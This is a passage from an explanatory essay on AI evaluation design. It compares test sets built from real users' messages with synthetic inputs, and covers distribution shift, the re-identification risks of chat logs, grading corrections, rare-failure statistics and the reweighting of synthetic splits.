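In *K-BROWSECOMP*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a benchmark for agents that search the Korean web. Annotators rather than users wrote 300 of its questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 100. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.887. Using length alone, it reached 0.789, because the generated questions averaged 248 characters and the human ones 174. Using topic alone, it reached 0.777, since entertainment made up 36% of the human questions and 9% of the generated ones. Length, topic and the form of reasoning together gave 0.828,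 so most of the difference was in features a developer could have adjusted.

The success rates of the agents tell a less uniform story.

| Model | Human-written questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12.0% | 15.0% |

The generated questions are equally easy to tell apart from the human-written ones whichever model is tested, but GPT-5.5 scores 20 points lower on the generated ones, while Gemini scores almost the same on both. Four Korean speakers with 30 minutes per question solved 8 of 30 generated questions and 1 of 30 human-written ones. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the same generated questions and 15 of the human-written ones. The samples are small, but the reversal is probably due to how Lee and colleagues chose the generated questions. They kept a question only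 if two other language models had failed it, which selected for questions that models find hard.

The AUC can't predict the gap because the classifier uses only the inputs, not the system's results on them. If the only difference were that every synthetic question ended with a question mark and no user-typed question did, the AUC would be 1, but a system that ignored punctuation would score the same on both sets. The gap depends on whether the kinds of input that are more common in one set are easier or harder for the system, which varies from system to system.

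A low AUC doesn't guarantee that a system will score similarly on both splits, either. If no classifier could do better than 0.5, the two splits would come from the same distribution and every system would have the same expected score on both, but a real classifier may have missed a difference. Søgaard and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish two sections of a standard news collection with 64% accuracy, and the collection from their new sample with 69%. The new text was only slightly easier to distinguish, but their grammar tagger still did worse on it.

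The test is most useful for finding out what to fix. A developer can first run it on users' inputs from two months, to learn how easily the classifier tells one month's inputs from the other's. If synthetic inputs are much easier to pick out than that, the developer can match them to users' inputs on length and topic, then run both the classifier and the system again. Any gap in scores that remains after matching must come from something other than length and topic, such as missing information or the way the builders selected the questions.

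## Arguments for and against building tests from user data

Before developers can test on users' inputs, they have to get permission to use the logs, split them properly and find people to grade the responses. The argument for doing this work has two premises: saying that a system works well in use means saying that it handles its users' inputs well, and test writers can't foresee those inputs. If both are true, a test has to include inputs from users to support the claim that a system works well in use.

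### How far the argument goes

The first premise is true by definition for a claim such as "the assistant handles 80% of our lawyers' requests". But developers also claim that a model can answer graduate-level science questions, which doesn't depend on how often anyone asks them, or that it will never help to build a weapon, which covers requests that nobody has sent yet. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluators, advises testers to consider whether a test is meant to predict a real-world outcome or to measure an abstract concept, and the argument for user data applies to tests of the first kind.

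The second premise is too strong. The generator behind ChinaTravel covered 15 of the 100 types of requirement that people later asked for, and test authors do better once they have seen some real examples. Guessing how often each kind of request will arrive is much harder. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, recommend synthetic inputs for several purposes but warn that such inputs can't show how common a failure is in production.

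Users' conversations also help developers find failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had models search old ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour.

Developers need some inputs from users to support a claim about how often a system succeeds in use, but they don't have to build the whole test from those inputs.

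### Consent and re-identification

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used models with web search to look for the research that the 125 scientists among them had described. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned a published work, Li linked 6 to the specific publication, spending less than $0.50 and about four minutes on each interview. Some of these were dissertations, which have only one author. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and found 53 that pointed to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors.

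Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. But the interviewer's script for the general workforce included the assurance that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". People can't weigh the risk properly if they don't know how little information it takes to identify them.

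Interviewees describe their work at length, but messages to a chatbot are often short. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether these messages can also identify the people who typed them. They compared embeddings of the most recent quarter of conversations in SWE-chat and WildChat with embeddings of earlier conversations whose authors the attacker already knew. The attack correctly matched at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of about 30 SWE-chat users, and for up to about 10% of WildChat users. At the same setting, it also wrongly matched up to 10% of the users it had no record of. Pham and colleagues had already removed file paths, links, usernames and repository names from the SWE-chat messages. Rewriting the text to disguise its style made almost no difference.

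The attacker in this experiment is a company with a history of named conversations, so the figures don't apply to a stranger who downloads a public dataset. But a stranger can search the web. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), which uses synthetic interviews based on real people's public information, at least one attacker identified 85.3% of a sample of identifiable transcripts after the researchers masked the names.

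These results are worrying for tests built from experts' messages. A developer returns to the same project for months, and a specialist may be one of only a few people working on a problem. The most useful messages for testing a professional tool are therefore probably among the easiest to trace. Even if a clinician agrees to share their messages, they can't consent for the patients described in them.

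EU privacy law doesn't cover anonymous data, but regulators define "anonymous" strictly. Under the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data are anonymous if nobody could realistically isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about that person. The risk must be insignificant but need not be zero. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal ban. If even a few people remain identifiable, the law generally treats the whole dataset as personal. The guidelines are a draft, and the consultation on them ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar position in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* and suggests checking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify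 someone. It is reviewing that guidance after a 2025 change in the law.

The best reply is that a company can test on users' messages without publishing them. It can ask users for permission, remove identifiers, restrict access to the messages and publish only the scores. Williams and colleagues did much the same for the ChatGPT forecasts. The company should still treat the messages as personal data. If it hires outside graders who work on its instructions, the messages are personal data in their hands too, even if they could never identify anyone, because the EDPB judges whether data is personal from the company's perspective.

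### Closed data and missing answers

If the messages stay private, outsiders have to trust the company's score, as they do with CursorBench. Public conversations partly solve this problem. For each of 18 faults, Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by the rates found with WildChat and again by the rates in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the public data were a useful but unreliable guide to which model was worse.

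An independent body could also hold the data. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets hidden from their developers, as Bordoloi (2026) reported in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. The programme starts with image analysis, so it doesn't yet cover users' conversations. A similar arrangement for chat logs would let outsiders check a company's score without publishing anyone's messages, though users would have to trust one more organisation.

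Users' messages also come without correct answers. A question generated from a page has its answer on that page, but somebody has to work out what a good response to "Timetable?" would be. For legal or medical requests, this may require an expensive expert. Language models can do most of the grading, but NAAIMES advises checking them against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automatic grading can lead testers to favour whatever is easy to score automatically.

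A small number of expert grades can correct a large number of model grades. Let the model grade all $N$ responses, with grades $g_i$, and let experts grade a random $n$ of them, with grades $h_j$. The corrected score is the model's average plus the average difference on the responses that both graded:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(h_j - g_j\right).$$

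Suppose the true success rate is 70% and the model disagrees with the experts on 10% of responses, equally often in each direction. With 100 expert grades alone, the margin of error is about 9 points. Adding 2,000 model grades reduces it to about 6.5 points. Experts alone would need to grade about 190 responses to match that. A worse grading model would widen the margin but wouldn't bias the result, as long as experts still grade a random sample of responses.

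### Users who change, leave or have not arrived

A test built from last year's messages may not suit this year's users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared groups of WildChat messages on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96, but messages from different periods averaged 0.54.

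Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on messages from one period or group of users and tested them on another. Models trained only on earlier messages lost 44% of comparisons with models whose training data ran up to the test period, and won 37%. The researchers grouped users by when they first used the service and how many messages they sent per day. Models trained on one group lost about 87% of comparisons on another group's messages and won 2%.

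Differences between users don't easily explain the size of the second gap. The user groups' messages were slightly more alike than those from different periods, yet the losses were far larger. One reason may be that the two models in each comparison over time had trained on many messages from the same months. Also, some heavy users repeatedly sent variations of one template, so the training data from the test group may have included near-copies of the test messages. These results come from training small models and don't show how much a test score would drift.

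To keep up with changing traffic, testers can regularly replace part of the user-typed split and run both the old and the new system on each new batch. Synthetic inputs also go out of date, and without logs testers may not notice.

A harder problem is that the system influences what people ask, so logs can overstate how well it works and understate the value of fixing its weaknesses. Suppose that 20% of requests to a tax assistant concern foreign income. The assistant succeeds on 40% of those and 90% of the rest, for an overall score of 80%. After poor answers, some users stop asking about foreign income, and its share of requests falls to 5%. The score on new logs rises to 87.5%, although the assistant hasn't improved. If the developers then raised its success rate on foreign income to 90%, the score on new logs would rise by only 2.5 points, compared with 10 points under the original mix.

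There is little direct evidence on the size of this effect. People who used Asta for longer asked for broad exploration less often, which is consistent with the effect, but their needs may have changed as their projects progressed. Developers can look for the effect by scoring new users' first sessions separately, since new users haven't yet learned what the system does badly. They can also ask former users what they wanted, and use synthetic items, scored separately, to keep testing the kinds of request that users have stopped making.

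Early users may also differ from later ones. The people who installed a logging tool for SWE-chat are unlikely to represent all the developers who will use a coding agent in two years. This objection matters less when the claim is about the kind of user who supplied the data. A company that sells a tool to radiologists should want radiologists' messages, even if those messages are a poor guide to what patients ask. For a broader claim, the company can recruit some of the missing users or report results by group.

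The case for synthetic inputs is strongest before launch, when there are no users to collect data from. Without tests, teams tend to discover problems only in production, where fixing one failure can create others, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Developers can borrow logs from a similar product, but those logs reflect that product's users. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) trained simulated users on different collections of real chats and gave them the same goals and the same assistant. In 59% to 75% of cases, a classifier trained only on the real chats could still identify which of two collections a simulated user came from, compared with 50% for guessing. A survey or a small pilot with intended users is a better start, and the lack of user data is no longer a reason to prefer synthetic inputs once the product has users.

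### What synthetic inputs do better

Random samples of users' messages cover unusual requests poorly. If one request in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 300 messages has a 74% chance of containing none. A developer can generate 20 such requests in a minute.

Husain and Shankar suggest a systematic way to generate synthetic inputs. For a recipe app, the developer might list diets, cuisines and levels of complexity, then combine them. Three options on each list give 27 combinations. A language model removes the impossible combinations and, in a separate step, turns each remaining one into a request. Asking a model for "test queries" without this structure tends to produce generic and repetitive ones.

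The second step still needs checking. In their example, the combination of vegan, Italian and multi-step becomes a request for a dairy-free lasagne to prepare a day ahead. A beef lasagne without cheese would satisfy that request. If the grader requires a vegan recipe, it will mark a correct response wrong, and if it doesn't, the test no longer covers vegan requests.

Synthetic inputs also allow controlled comparisons. Kim and colleagues could shorten a request while keeping the code and tests the same, and K-Bench could present the same 200 patients to every model. Two users in a log almost never differ in just one respect. A fixed synthetic set can also be free of personal data, so a developer can keep it for years, publish it and rerun it on every version of a system.

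These advantages depend on a model's ability to write plausible inputs. The hamel.dev article *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) lists cases where that ability is doubtful, including specialised documents and languages and users underrepresented in training data. It also lists medicine, law and emergency response, where subtle omissions can have serious consequences. Expert users often work with these documents or in these fields, so developers of professional tools have more reason than most to compare synthetic inputs with real ones.

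### Rare failures and the rule of three

Even a very large sample of users' messages says little about very rare failures. If each conversation independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

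This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommended to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. If one million independent conversations produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about three per million. A service with ten million conversations a day could then have 30 failures a day.

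The limit is higher if the grader misses failures, rising to six per million if it catches only half of them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time.

A modest test is enough for common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how much a clean result on 520 prompts should lower the odds that a system has a given failure rate rather than half that rate. The odds fall by a factor of about 14 when the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by less than a quarter when they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

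Targeted attacks can provide much more evidence per attempt. The same paper describes a hypothetical attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 without a failure, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of them and safe models on 0.05%. In practice, an attack's success rates are hard to know, and one that succeeds almost as often against safe models would provide far less evidence.

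As a middle course, Williams and colleagues propose sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 mentions an overdose. A developer who checks 100,000 conversations that mention one and finds no failures can put the failure rate at no more than 3 per 100,000 such conversations, which adds at most 3 failures per 100 million conversations overall. A random sample would need 100 million conversations to reach the same limit. But the result covers only failures in conversations that mention an overdose, and somebody has to think of checking those conversations.

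### Reweighting a synthetic split

The same kind of correction can adjust a synthetic split to match users' mix of requests. Each item's weight is its request type's share among users divided by that type's share in the split. The synthetic split used to test Systems A and B had 90% detailed and 10% terse requests, while users send 30% detailed and 70% terse. Each detailed item therefore gets a weight of 1/3 and each terse item a weight of 7.

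With those weights, system A scores 62 and system B scores 67.2, so the developer now picks the right system. The cost is precision, because the result depends heavily on a few terse items. The effective sample size measures this. For a split of 1,000 items, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{\left(900 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 100 \times 7\right)^2}{900 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 100 \times 49} = \frac{1000^2}{5000} = 200 .$$

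After weighting, the 1,000 items give about as much precision as 200 items drawn in users' proportions, and the margin of error on A's score grows from about 2 points to 7. When the weights average 1, the effective sample size, as a fraction of the actual size, is one over the mean squared weight, the form used in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A developer who can generate more items can do better by making 300 detailed and 700 terse ones, which restores the effective size to 1,000.

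Neither method brings A's score down to the true 58.5, because users' terse requests are harder for A than the synthetic ones. Weights change how much each kind of request counts but don't affect how hard the requests within a kind are. Even a million synthetic items would give A a score of 62, with a very small and misleading margin of error.

Reweighting also can't make up for kinds of request missing from the split. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which weights a model's results on one benchmark to predict its score on another, assumes that the first benchmark covers everything in the second. It treats widely varying weights as a sign that the first needs more varied items. In the Warsaw survey, 7.5% of questions were about the academic calendar, which the generated questions didn't cover. If a system's reweighted score on everything else were 80%, its overall score could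 be from 74% to 81.5%.

Reweighting does have a privacy advantage, because the developer needs only a count of each kind of request and can delete the messages after counting them. That makes it a reasonable choice for a company that can't keep its users' text, but the company won't detect an error like the 3.5 points in A's score.

### A design that uses both

A workable test has a large synthetic split for coverage and a smaller user-typed split to support claims about real use. The synthetic split should include every important kind of request, however rare, and a separate set of targeted tests for severe dangers. The user-typed split should be a random sample of requests from people and dates that the developers did not use during development. With 400 independent requests, the margin of error on a score near 60% is about 5 points, which is enough for many decisions but not for choosing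 between two nearly equal systems.

Scores on synthetic items and on users' requests should be kept separate. If system A scored 86% on 2,000 synthetic items and 58.5% on 400 users' requests, the pooled score would be 81.4%, which depends mostly on how many synthetic items the developer happened to generate. Kucia and Gawlik treat a mismatch between the two kinds of input as itself a warning about deployment. A developer who finds a large gap can grade more users' requests of the kinds where the gap is widest and add synthetic items that resemble the failures, but the next test will then need new requests from users.

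Readers can interpret a score on user-typed inputs only if they know where the inputs came from. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define what they are measuring, specify its scope and acknowledge what they have left out. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 27.0% used convenience samples, meaning whatever items were easily available, and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge."

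The statement should be specific. The developer of a drafting assistant for law firms, for example, might report that 140 lawyers at two firms typed the 400 requests in October, that 62% of the lawyers it asked agreed to take part, and that it randomly drew at most five requests from each lawyer. It might also say that it excluded requests with attached files, which made up 30% of the traffic, and that two lawyers graded a random quarter of the responses to check the grading model. A third firm that mostly wants to attach contracts for review would know that the score doesn't cover its main use.
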